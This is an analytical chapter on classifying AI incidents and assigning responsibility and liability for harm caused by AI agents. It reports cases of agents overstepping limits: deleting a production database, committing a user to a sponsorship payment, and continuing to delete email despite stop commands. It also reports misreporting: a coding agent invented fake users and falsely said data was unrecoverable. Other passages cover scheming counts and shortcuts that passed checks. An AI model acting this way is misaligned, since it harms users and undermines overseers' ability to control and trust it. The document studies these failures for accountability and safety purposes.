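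Software makes part of this easier to study, because researchers can have different models analyse the same system. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA. For every control action, it creates a blank entry for each of the four kinds of unsafe action, so a model cannot skip one, but the content of the entries still depends on the model. When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of strong models arrived at 26 of the 29 safety principles the researchers were looking for, and a weaker pair arrived at 15.

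Tetteh and colleagues also found that measured agreement depends on how the lists are compared. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement whenever two models used different names for the same controller. Later, comparing the lists by meaning showed 43 to 61 percentage points more agreement than counting shared words. Reports by two people could similarly seem to disagree more than they do if one person blames "poor supervision" and the other blames "no second operator".

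Knowing how an event ended also affects how people judge what led to it. In a 1991 experiment, Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which a patient had been injured. Some read that the injury was temporary, and others read the same case with a permanent injury. Reviewers rated the care appropriate 31 percentage points less often when the injury was permanent, although the care was identical. If Railway had recovered PocketOS's data within minutes, many people would probably have judged the agent's guess less harshly.

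Dobbe describes how this kind of hindsight leads investigators to focus on what an operator did wrong and overlook what made sense at the time. Investigators using CAST counter it by asking why each controller's decision seemed reasonable. They can also give the records up to the moment of decision to a colleague who doesn't know what happened next, and ask what that colleague would have done. An STPA written before the incident also helps because it shows which dangers people could foresee.

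Different methods bring out different factors in the same accident. In 2012 Paul Salmon and colleagues applied AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP to the deaths of six students and their teacher in the Mangatepopo gorge in New Zealand, and the three analyses identified overlapping but different sets of factors. In 2014 Peter Underwood and Patrick Waterson compared AcciMap, STAMP and a model based on Reason's Swiss cheese model by applying them to the 2007 train derailment at Grayrigg in England. They concluded that all three could take account of the whole system, but that STAMP expressed the ideas of systems theory more clearly and the other two presented the findings more concisely. Their comparison counts against the claim that the Swiss cheese model is obsolete, at least when the analyst already thinks in terms of systems.

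Such comparisons have two weaknesses. The same few researchers usually apply every method, so what they learn from the first analysis can carry over to the next. They also have no independently known correct answer to check against, so a longer list of factors may be more complete or just less selective. Researchers could avoid both problems by borrowing the idea behind Who&When Pro. They could plant a known weakness in a simulated workplace, let an accident happen, and give the records to separate groups of analysts, each trained in one method. This would show which groups found the weakness, but it would reveal less about harms like the duplicate refund, because researchers can plant only the weaknesses they have thought of.

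## What incident records show about where harm begins

An investigation of one accident cannot show how often harm begins with a model, its users or the organisation around them. Public databases of AI incidents hold thousands of cases, but any estimate drawn from them depends heavily on which cases they include and on the rule for labelling each case.

### A count by layer

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, pooled three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository (which also records controversies over algorithms) and the OECD's monitor of news reports. Merging duplicates and removing reports of mere hazards left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. To study whether companies warn investors about harms like these, they kept only the 1,901 incidents in which a company that supplied or deployed the system had filed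 reports with the SEC, the US securities regulator, both before and after the event.

Each incident was assigned to one of three layers, capability, human interaction or systemic, which come from Weidinger and colleagues' work on testing AI systems. If harm arose at several layers, the first one counted. Harm from a wrong output to the person it concerns therefore belongs to the capability layer. Harm from a working system that somebody uses against a victim belongs to the human interaction layer, and harm that exists only in aggregate belongs to the systemic layer.

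| Layer where harm first arose | Incidents | Share | Company never disclosed this type of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1,107 | 58% | 44% |
| Human interaction | 472 | 25% | 58% |
| Systemic | 315 | 17% | 60% |

(The table leaves out seven incidents whose type of risk companies had stopped disclosing by their next filing.)

The rule is to classify an incident by its first harm, which may come well after the first thing that went wrong. In December 2018 a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Allmendinger and colleagues place this incident at the capability layer because officials said that a robot caused it. Somebody had earlier put the can where a robot could puncture it, but that harmed nobody at the time, so it doesn't count under the rule. The 58% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the source of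 a harm lies in the AI system.

The coders also recorded whether each harm came from the use the provider intended or from misuse. Harm from intended use includes harm caused by errors, bias and poor design. Misuse includes cases where the system worked as designed and somebody used it to do harm. The study publishes no totals for this label. The nearest figures are for a risk category called "malicious actors and misuse", which makes up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 matched with a filing. Much of the difference arises because 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents in this category have no identified supplier or deployer, so they could not be matched.

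This could change which layer has the most incidents. If all malicious use belonged to human interaction, and the remaining incidents divided among the layers as they do in the smaller sample, human interaction would account for just over half of the 9,001 incidents and capability for a little more than a third. The first assumption is too strong, since mass disinformation is often systemic, but capability's lead in the smaller sample may well come from leaving out incidents with no listed company.

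Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every incident, and a smaller language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently labelled a tenth of them. Over three runs, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.73 to 0.80 on the layer and 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk. Opus also scored 0.92 against a human coder on 100 incidents, but that figure pools all the labels, so it is weak evidence of agreement on the layer. Both models come from Anthropic, so they may misread some cases in the same way.

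For half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither in its filings beforehand nor in its next filing. Filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of "social system harms", such as disinformation and damage to the information ecosystem. Even this matching standard is loose, since a sentence like Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed" can count as disclosure. Securities law requires companies to disclose only risks that matter to investors, so an omission does not necessarily break any rule. But because of these omissions, filings add little to what journalists have found. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and Amazon's annual reports before and after the warehouse accident mentioned no harm from AI.

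### Six mechanisms

Another approach is to classify harms by how they came about. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes six mechanisms derived from a review of more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database. Hoffmann then applied them to a random sample of 200. Three of the mechanisms are intentional (systems designed to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems), and three are unintentional.

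- An AI failure is an error, malfunction or bias in the system. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. It handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy wrongly, and its calculations were incorrect for more than 19% of recipients. Neither the state agency nor the vendor noticed until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.
- A failure of human oversight happens when people who should catch a system's mistakes do not. A testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating in an English exam that immigrants to the UK took for their visas. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid, yet reviewers rejected more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled visas on that basis.
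- Integration harm is a side effect of putting a working system into an unsuitable setting. Chicago's police adopted ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire, and were soon sending officers out on about 70 of its alerts a day. Officers then reached people who had called the emergency number later than before, and were less likely to make an arrest.

Hoffmann linked 89 of the 200 incidents to AI failure, far more than to any other mechanism. In another 48, it was impossible to tell whether somebody had built a system to do harm or misused an ordinary one. An incident can have several mechanisms, so the totals do not add up to 200.

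The exam case's classification depends on the choice of scheme. Hoffmann presents the case as a failure of oversight, because reviewers had an obvious sign that the software was unreliable. Under Allmendinger and colleagues' rule, it would probably be a capability case, since the software's wrong output came first. Chicago's slower police response would probably be systemic, because it shows up only in averages.

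Hoffmann's scheme makes the people around a system easier to see, but it requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm, which tends to exclude remote influences such as market pressure. Hoffmann also treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise, because outsiders rarely know what a developer foresaw.

### Counting incidents that involve agents

Most of these cases involve software that scores, ranks or recognises things. To count agent incidents separately, researchers need a test for whether an agent was involved, and their tests differ widely.

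Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, found 695 incidents involving AI agents in the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository as of June 2026. They define an agent as a system that perceives its environment, reasons with some autonomy and acts towards a user's goals. They searched for 98 products that fitted this definition, for incidents tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". They then checked 950 candidates against news reports and kept those that involved a real agent, an actual failure or harm, and a breakdown between the agent and the people using or encountering it. Two researchers independently screened 50 of the candidates, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.85.

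The definition is broad enough to include an Alexa speaker that played loud music at 2 a.m. and a chatbot that invented newspaper articles. In 453 of the incidents, the user was involved in each contribution the system made. The agent took the lead in the other 242, which is a better figure for agents like the one at PocketOS. The team also checked 280 of the 2,775 records that its search had not selected and found that 23 qualified, which suggests that the search missed about 230 incidents in total.

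*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. It separates cases in which an agent acted from cases in which someone attacked an agent, and from cases in which a system's output led a person to act. An agent "acted" if it took the consequential step without a human choice in between. Of the 380 records that met this definition, 124 involved actual harm, and most of the rest were demonstrations by security researchers. The coders marked 113 of the 487 records as debatable on who or what acted. A second reviewer checked every label but could see the first curator's choices, so there is no independent measure of agreement. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

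A more recent count is much higher. According to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), the Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK's AI Security Institute funds, counted over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice June's total. The observatory selects incidents by the system's behaviour rather than the kind of product, and Eastern Eye reports that it requires clear evidence suggesting scheming or something related to it. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as an AI system's covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The cases range from minor rule-breaking to lying to users and getting around requirements for human approval. A month's total can therefore exceed Kumar and colleagues' count of actual harms over several years without contradicting it. The rise from June to July may reflect worse behaviour,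 wider use of agents or more people reporting incidents.

### One deletion under six schemes

The PocketOS deletion is a useful test because its details are public. The first three rows of the table give published labels, and the last three apply each scheme's published definitions to the case.

| Scheme | What it classifies | Result for PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Type of risk and main cause | Lack of capability or robustness; AI |
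| OECD | Kind of harm and who suffered it | Economic and reputational harm to businesses and consumers |
| Wang and colleagues | What people could do about the failure | No timely intervention |
| Kumar and colleagues | Who acted, and whether there was an attacker | Agent acted; no attacker |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Where harm first arose | Capability |
| Hoffmann | How the harm came about | AI failure |

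None of these labels is wrong, but they suggest different repairs. Someone who sees "lack of capability" in the AI Incident Database would look for a better model. Wang and colleagues' label draws attention to the nine seconds in which nobody could intervene, and so to the delay that Railway later added. The OECD entry lists who was hurt but has no field for where the harm began.

The token's role is the hardest to identify from these labels. Allmendinger and colleagues' codebook gives "an agent deleting files" as an example of a system that lacks capability or robustness, so a coder has no reason to look for another cause. Kumar and colleagues come closer to capturing the token's role because they also tag security mechanisms, including the abuse of credentials and privileges, and allow several tags per record. Wang and colleagues also have a suitable category, for permissions that extend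 beyond their original purpose, but they use PocketOS to illustrate a different category.

Two careful people can also apply the same scheme to one event and place the source of harm differently. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* describes how Claude Code, a coding agent, deleted a website's live systems and backups during a server migration. The entry includes a summary and an explanation of why the event counts as an incident, both written by a language model. The summary attributes the event to overreliance and insufficient safeguards, while the explanation refers to the AI system's malfunction. Under Allmendinger and colleagues' definitions, overreliance belongs to human interaction and a malfunction to capability, so the entry could be classified under either.

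### What the records leave out

The way cases are discovered can produce a pattern that looks causal. Kumar and colleagues compared 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, by how independently the system had worked. The share of records with actual harm rises steeply with autonomy. But security researchers find many flaws in assistants and report them before anybody gets hurt, which adds harmless cases and lowers the share for assistants. The last column, calculated from the registry's figures, leaves out these reports and demonstrations.

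| Autonomy in the event | Records | With actual harm | Actual harm among attacks and failures in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 6 of 7 |
| Needed approval | 25 | 8% | 2 of 2 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 40 of 52 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 30 of 33 |

The steep rise disappears. More autonomous agents may still be more dangerous, but these records cannot show this because nobody knows how many agents of each kind ran without trouble.

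Near misses are also scarce. The AI Incident Database accepts some, but Allmendinger and colleagues removed news reports in which no harm had occurred. If an agent deletes a volume today and the customer restores it within Railway's 48-hour delay, journalists probably won't write about it. Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report a control that worked. Databases therefore contain many more examples of failed safeguards than of successful ones, which makes the successful ones easy to underrate.

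Many harmful events never become public. Reporters favour dramatic stories, large companies and English-speaking countries. Coverage of public cases is also patchy. When Wang and colleagues compared small sets of incidents with "agent" in the title from their two databases, they found only six of the 30 distinct incidents in both. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news reports into 14 themes and finds that some receive a declining share of coverage. A theme's share can decline even while the harm itself grows.

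Slow and diffuse harms rarely have a date or a single victim, so they are seldom recorded as incidents. Hoffmann mentions AI's energy use, how overreliance on AI affects education, and how AI companions affect human relationships. The share of incidents at the systemic layer, 17%, is therefore a poor measure of how much of AI's harm is systemic.

For agents, incident records are weakest on details that are not public. Kumar and colleagues included a field for each agent's access to tools, but it is "unknown" in all 487 records. For 390 of them, the sources have no information on how any safeguard performed. Wang and colleagues add that neither of their databases records how many actions an agent took after the last human input, or whether anyone could undo the result. Outsiders cannot easily reconstruct the missing facts. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that agents combine tools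 and data sources while they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. Usually only the companies involved have the logs that Ezell and colleagues want investigators to obtain. The public knows about PocketOS's token because Crane chose to write about it.

### Conclusions that survive

A selective collection can still prove that something happens. In 77 of Kumar and colleagues' records, an agent acted without being triggered by an attacker, and somebody suffered actual harm. Some of these records may be mislabelled, but all 77 would have to be for the whole group to disappear. Developers will miss such cases if they test agents only against attackers, as InjecAgent does. Each of its 1,054 security tests contains an attacker's instruction. Missing cases also don't undo the finding that a working system can cause harm through its setting, provided that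 the Chicago evaluation was sound.

The list of failure types also seems fairly complete for events that reach the public. All 23 incidents that Wang and colleagues' search had missed fitted one of their 12 existing categories. However, the people who judged the fit had also devised the categories, and they had deliberately excluded harms that did not arise between agents and people. Wang and colleagues conclude more broadly that the way a company deploys an agent determines what users can see, stop and undo. This is convincing for individual cases such as PocketOS, but we can't tell from their sample how often deployment matters more than the model, because they selected incidents in which the interaction had broken down.

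Companies had warned in advance of 62% of system failures and 1% of social system harms. To test whether this gap would appear if disclosure had nothing to do with the kind of harm, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within each year. In the shuffled data, companies had warned of 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms, a much smaller gap. The gap also remained among the 13 companies involved in both kinds of incident. Its size is less certain because it depends on how broadly risks are categorized. With seven broad categories instead of 24 narrow ones, the undisclosed share of social system harms falls from 98% to 58%, compared with 33% for system failures.

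Incident records don't give a reliable percentage for where harm begins. The capability layer's lead depends on a rule that favours the first visible damage and on a sample that leaves out most malicious use, so an investigator should not start a new case by assuming a 58% chance that the model is to blame. The records are more useful for suggesting possible causes to check, such as a permission left in place after it was no longer needed or a reviewer who approved almost everything.

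## Delegation, supervision and responsibility

A reviewer who approved almost all of an agent's requests may have been careless or had only seconds to consider each one. Public records seldom show which, though it greatly affects whether the reviewer should be held responsible for the harm. Similar doubts arise about the user who gave the agent a vague task and the company that sold it. To resolve these doubts, an investigator needs to know what each party delegated, what they could still see and stop, and what others could fairly have expected of them.

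### Handing over a task

Economists analyse delegation with principal-agent theory. A principal, such as a homeowner, gives a task to an agent, such as a builder, who knows more about the work and may not want exactly what the homeowner wants. Chan and colleagues draw on this theory for their four characteristics of agency, treating people as the principals and algorithmic systems as the agents.

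*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. When Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

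Heyneman's instructions were incomplete, as nearly all instructions are. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that writing instructions for every possible situation would take far too much work. A human assistant would probably have understood that a request to arrange meetings did not authorize spending $31,000. Heyneman also lacked information that the agent had, because he didn't learn of the negotiation until morning.

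It is harder to say whether the agent had a different aim. Chan and colleagues think it makes sense to speak of an algorithmic system's incentives, while van de Poel would deny that it has any intentions. An agent that pursued the assigned goal too eagerly would have done the same things at Davos, and a spending cap would have worked in either case. The agent's aim matters more for supervision. If an agent only misunderstands its task, its reports are at least honest evidence of what it did. But Gabison and Xian point to research in which language models told evaluators what they wanted to hear or induced false beliefs, and a principal who relied on such reports could miss the problem.

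Principals usually deal with these difficulties by monitoring their agents or rewarding them for good results, but it is unclear what would count as a reward for a deployed language model. A human contractor can also turn down an unsuitable job, whereas Gabison and Xian doubt that current agents can meaningfully give or refuse consent. Principals must therefore rely mostly on monitoring, and they have more to monitor than with older machines. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) point out that people have long delegated actions to devices such as seat belts, but that users of AI agents also delegate discretion, the judgement about how to do the task.

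### Permission for each step, harm from the whole

Most controls on agents apply to single operations, such as running a command or opening a file. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) argues that this is the wrong level, because users ask for a task and the harm lies in the outcome. A log could show that the user approved 47 operations and still not show what outcome they would lead to.

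The refund agent in the STPA example shows why stricter limits on single operations do not solve this. It could pay up to £100 without approval. The permission system checks each payment against that limit, but the retailer loses money whenever the payments on one order add up to more than it owes. If it owes £80, cutting the limit to £20 would not prevent a loss, because the agent could make five payments; only a check on the running total would prevent one. The calendar agent that revealed a medical appointment is a harder case, because no simple sum would show that reading a calendar and then sending an email had disclosed something private.

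Huang's own cases fit the argument less well. An entrepreneur spent days building a product with Replit's coding agent and wrote his key constraints in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, invented 4,000 fake users, and wrongly told him that he could not recover the data. At Amazon, a coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment, which led to a 13-hour outage. Some weeks earlier, Amazon had set a target for engineers to use the tool for at least 80% of their weekly work. Deleting a cloud environment sounds like one drastic operation, and an ordinary confirmation step might have stopped it. Some harms do build up from acceptable steps, but an investigator should first check whether any single step was plainly unacceptable.

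As a remedy, Huang cites a Google DeepMind proposal that nobody should assign a task to an agent unless software can verify the outcome. Huang would call assigning a task without such verification a licence rather than a delegation. This rule suits refunds and database migrations, but it would rule out a literature review, because no program can yet certify that one is complete and fair. People routinely delegate such work to each other. For open-ended tasks, it seems more realistic to specify outcomes the agent must not cause and to enforce those limits outside the agent.

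### What supervisors can see and stop

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team was testing coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent's results fell within the permitted margin, and the scientists at first counted the run as a success. When they reviewed the agent's steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

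In another task, an agent had to label the moments when a walking fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher, Ryo, could check the labels quickly on a plot. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so their two lines should rise and fall in turn, and if they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But some errors don't show up in the plot. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame without causing an error in the code or making the plot look wrong.

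Passi and Singh conclude that supervisors need to know what the agent can and cannot do, see clearly what it is doing, control it, and be able to intervene in time. They find that companies tend to supply the means of intervening, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, but neglect to help supervisors understand and observe the agent. Complete logs do not solve the problem, because they can take too long to read. In an earlier study that they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The messages totaled 7,230 words, or about half an hour of reading. Supervisors also cannot easily learn an agent's weaknesses in advance. Huang reports that 25 of the 30 leading agents examined for the MIT AI Agent Index had no published internal safety evaluations.

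A supervisor can also know enough to judge an agent's actions and be able to see them, but be unable to stop them. A researcher at Meta asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete, and told it not to act until she said so. According to Huang, the agent's memory system dropped that instruction and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She noticed and sent several stop commands from her phone, but the deletions continued until she shut the program down by hand.

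The laboratory evidence comes from specialists who had time to examine each run. Supervisors in a busy office would probably miss more errors, but the fieldwork gives no rate of missed errors. The team also reviewed most runs after they had finished, so the evidence applies more to auditing than to watching an agent at work. Passi and Singh expect watching an agent to be even harder, because the supervisor has to interpret the same mass of detail before the agent moves on. They add that very reliable agents can be harder to supervise than poor ones, because of the complacency that the NTSB described after the Tempe crash.

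### When a supervisor's failure is a source

Suppose a supervisor has to approve or refuse 960 requests in an eight-hour day, and a proper check takes two minutes. Even without a break, the supervisor can check only 240. If nothing marks out the dangerous requests in advance, about three-quarters of them will get through unchecked. If one of them does harm, the approval will pass the but-for test, and if nobody else could have approved the request, the supervisor's degree of responsibility will be 1. These tests establish what a refusal would have changed, but not whether the supervisor had any real chance of knowing that this was the request to refuse.

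An investigator can fill that gap by asking whether another trained person, with the same screen, the same 30 seconds and the same authority, would probably have stopped the harm. If so, the supervisor's failure is a good candidate for the source of the harm. If not, the supervisor failed because the task was impossible, and the investigator should find out who set the workload and what they knew about it.

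Where we locate the source of harm can depend on the period we consider. At Tempe, the operator's distraction can reasonably be called the source of the death that night. But few other operators would have stayed attentive for months, so Uber's decision to rely on one person is a better source for the danger its test programme created.

Supervisors who cannot check every request still have choices. A supervisor with time for 240 checks could use them on payments and deletions, and approve changes to file names unchecked. They could also tell a manager that three-quarters of the requests were going unread. A supervisor who hid the backlog contributed to any harm that resulted, and so did a manager who heard about it and did nothing.

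### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe people who are blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation by shifting blame to the nearest human.

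Passi and Singh think that users of AI agents are at risk of this. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", since the agent would ask before consequential actions and they could interrupt it at any time. Passi and Singh reply that a pause button does not help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it, though the company can still cite the button if something goes wrong.

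Calling someone a crumple zone makes two claims that an investigator should check separately: that the person had little control over the failure, and that the person was blamed for it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in a New York federal court, lawyers filed a brief with court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and they kept defending it after others asked whether the decisions existed. The lawyers were the humans nearest to the AI's failure, and the judge blamed them for it. They were not a crumple zone, because they could have looked the decisions up and had a duty to do so.

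A firm's own documents often contain evidence about who had control. Passi and Singh recommend that before a firm adopts an agent, it should specify who can halt it, who can revoke its credentials and how much time they have for the work. They also recommend that the firm secure the right to see the vendor's logs after an incident. A firm that named a "human in charge" but did none of this has probably made that person a crumple zone, even if it didn't mean to. The firm itself may be in a similar position, because the companies that build agents decide much of what a customer can see and control.

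### The responsibility gap

If the nearest human had too little control to deserve the blame, somebody further away may deserve it, but *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that sometimes nobody does.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and knew enough to foresee what it would do.
2. When a machine learns from its surroundings, neither its maker nor its operator has enough control or foresight.
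3. Supervision cannot make up for this, because the machine may have information that the supervisor lacks, or may act too fast.
4. Therefore nobody is justly responsible for what the machine does as a result of its learning.

Matthias explains that an ordinary product's operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user. Someone who burns their house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A learning machine upsets this arrangement. In one example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The lift changed its own settings after installation, so the maker could not have predicted the delay, and the building's managers did nothing wrong.

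The argument's weakness is in what it requires people to control and foresee. The maker knew that a machine that learns by trial and error makes errors, as Matthias stresses, even though nobody could predict that this lift would strand this executive on this day. He dismisses such statistical knowledge because it guarantees nothing about a particular case, but we do not usually require a guarantee to hold someone responsible. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is responsible without having known which child it would be, or on which day. If general foresight is enough for responsibility, the second premise is false for most makers and operators. If responsibility requires foresight of the exact event, the first premise is too strict and would excuse the driver as well. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the lift's maker might be responsible for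 selling such lifts without proper warnings.

The second premise also equates control over a machine with control over what it has learned. Even when people cannot predict what an agent will do, they can control what it can access. No one at PocketOS could have foreseen the agent's guess about the volume, but a narrower token or a separate backup would have made the guess much less harmful.

The third premise is the strongest. Matthias gives the example of software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no pathologist, where requiring expert review would defeat the purpose. The laboratory evidence supports the general point. But someone decides to run a machine that nobody can supervise, and that person can answer for the decision. Matthias replies that society cannot do without such machines. That may be true of the diagnostic software, but PocketOS could have run its coding agent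 without access to a live database.

A smaller gap remains despite these objections. Sometimes everyone takes sensible precautions against a known risk, the benefits justify it, and the harm happens anyway. Matthias compares this to a technician losing a remote-controlled vehicle in a Martian sandstorm. We blame no one and share the loss. Such cases existed long before learning machines. Investigators should check the precautions before concluding that they have found one.

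### Many hands

Responsibility can also seem to disappear when people have plenty of control between them, but it is divided among too many of them. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. As *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) recounts, it was one of four barriers to accountability she identified in societies that depend on computers. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, using the computer as a scapegoat, and letting companies own software without being liable for it.

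At PocketOS, Crane knew where the token was and Railway knew what such tokens could do, but neither knew both. Each may still bear more than a small share of the responsibility. As the degrees of responsibility for that deletion showed, contributions need not add up to one, and two people can each be fully answerable for their own part. The main effect of having many people involved is therefore to make responsibility harder to prove, not to reduce it. The exception is a harm that results from many small decisions, each reasonable given what the person making it knew.

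Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, accepts that there may be no one to blame in such cases, but argues that software developers still have obligations. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at dinner, we expect the parents to apologise and help clean up, even though they did not do it. Parents who only scolded the child, as a stranger might, would have failed to understand something about being a parent. Goetze calls this relation moral entanglement, which arises when it is unclear where one's own agency ends and another's begins. Software developers choose the training data and the goal and decide when the system is ready, so their agency is mixed up with the system's behaviour. They therefore ought to apologise, help to put things right, explain what happened and review how they work.

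Goetze's standard separates a duty to respond from a finding of fault, which is useful in practice because the response doesn't have to wait until fault is established. Under this standard, Cursor and Anthropic owed the people affected by the PocketOS deletion an explanation whether or not either company had done anything wrong.

The account is less convincing about who should do what. Goetze holds that the duty is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity, which would excuse an engineer who cares little about the job. The duty also falls mainly on computing professionals, although their employers usually have the money, the logs and the power to withdraw a product. An engineer who apologises for a release that management rushed could become a moral crumple zone. Goetze correctly objects that legal solutions address liability rather than moral responsibility, but liability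 may matter more to a victim who needs compensation.

### Does the word "agent" shift the blame?

Critics of the word "agent" worry that it makes the computer a more convincing scapegoat. Some call AI agency a myth that hides the people who build and run these systems. Chan and colleagues share the worry but still use "agency" to describe how a system behaves, and insist that attributing it to software moves no moral responsibility away from people. Similarly, an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, and this does not require denying that the employee acted. Chan and colleagues add that people who rule out AI agency in advance will not notice when they are giving up their own agency.

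Their argument shows that agency and responsibility are separate ideas, but the critics are predicting what audiences will believe, and there is little evidence about that. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which people judging fictional robots mostly held the developers responsible, not the robots. That is mildly reassuring, although people may react differently to a real company that says its agent "went rogue". California's legislature responded to that possibility with AB 316, which Yao summarises. It prevents defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy alone as a defence. Writers can guard against it too by naming the people along with the software, for instance by saying that PocketOS's coding agent deleted the volume with a token that Railway had issued and Crane had stored.

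### Four rules for liability

Liability is the legal duty to pay for a harm. Different rules for assigning it give different people a reason to be careful, and the Davos sponsorship shows where the rules differ.

Under a fault rule, or negligence, a court asks who failed to take reasonable care. Gabison and Xian explain that American law usually applies this rule to services. A business that sends an unsuitable agent to do a job could be liable for negligent selection, and one that fails to monitor its agent could be liable for negligent supervision. Products often fall under strict liability, which makes sellers pay for harm from defects however careful they were. Software has features of both products and services. A fault rule suits people's moral intuitions, but it is hard to apply while nobody has established what reasonable care with an agent involves. For example, Heyneman went to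 sleep while his agent was working, which may have been careless or may be how agents are meant to be used.

Under a control rule, the court asks who decided how to do the work. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit on the job, because employers control the method. Someone who hires an independent contractor and specifies only the result generally isn't liable for the contractor's wrongs. Yao compares Heyneman to the contractor's client, because Heyneman set a goal and the agent chose the means. Liability would then fall on the company that built or deployed an agent able to make such commitments. Gabison and Xian assume instead that the principal has enough control to be liable as an employer would be. Either can be right, depending on how closely the user directs the agent. But under this rule, a user could reduce their liability by paying less attention. Yao tries to prevent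 this by assigning a share of the fault to users who knowingly give an agent blanket authority.

A third approach places liability on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose one task in 1,000 ends in an unwanted commitment of £20,000, an expected loss of £20 per task. For each task, watching the agent would cost the user £50 of their time, and a confirmation step would cost the developer 50p. If the user is liable, they will sensibly choose not to watch, and the losses will continue. If the developer is liable, it will add the confirmation step. In theory, the user could also pay the developer to add it, but the user would have to know about the risk, and people outside the contract, like the drivers at the rental counters, would have no say in it. Developers object that they cannot anticipate every use of their product, which is a good objection where the cheapest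 precaution depends on the setting, as it does with backups.

Yao's own proposal starts from the type of interaction and then picks a legal rule to match.

| Interaction | Example | Closest legal model | Who is mainly liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person controls each step | Search query | Ordinary product | Developer if the product is defective or lacks a warning |
| Person sets the goal, agent chooses the means | Davos sponsorship | Independent contractor | Developer or deployer, unless the user approved the means |
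| Person follows the system's advice | Invented court decisions | Professional relying on a consultant | The professional, or the developer if the system hid its uncertainty |
| Agent departs from any goal the user set | Companion chatbot that starts to encourage self-harm | Employee who abandons the job | Developer |

Under the scheme, a court would classify the harmful step rather than the whole incident. It would use the log to check whether the step served the user's goal, was within the agent's permissions, and crossed a serious boundary without confirmation. The PocketOS deletion would probably count as a means the agent chose. That suggests responsibility lies with Cursor, or with Railway as the provider of the tool, but the scheme offers little help in deciding how to divide liability between them.

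The last row of the table also relies on an imperfect analogy. When an employee abandons the job, which lawyers call a frolic, the employee is liable instead of the employer. Software cannot pay damages, so Yao uses product liability to hold the developer liable, which requires a separate argument that the agent's ability to drift was a defect. The scheme also depends heavily on logs, which may be kept by the company with the most to lose. Yao would let courts hold missing records against whoever controlled the logging.

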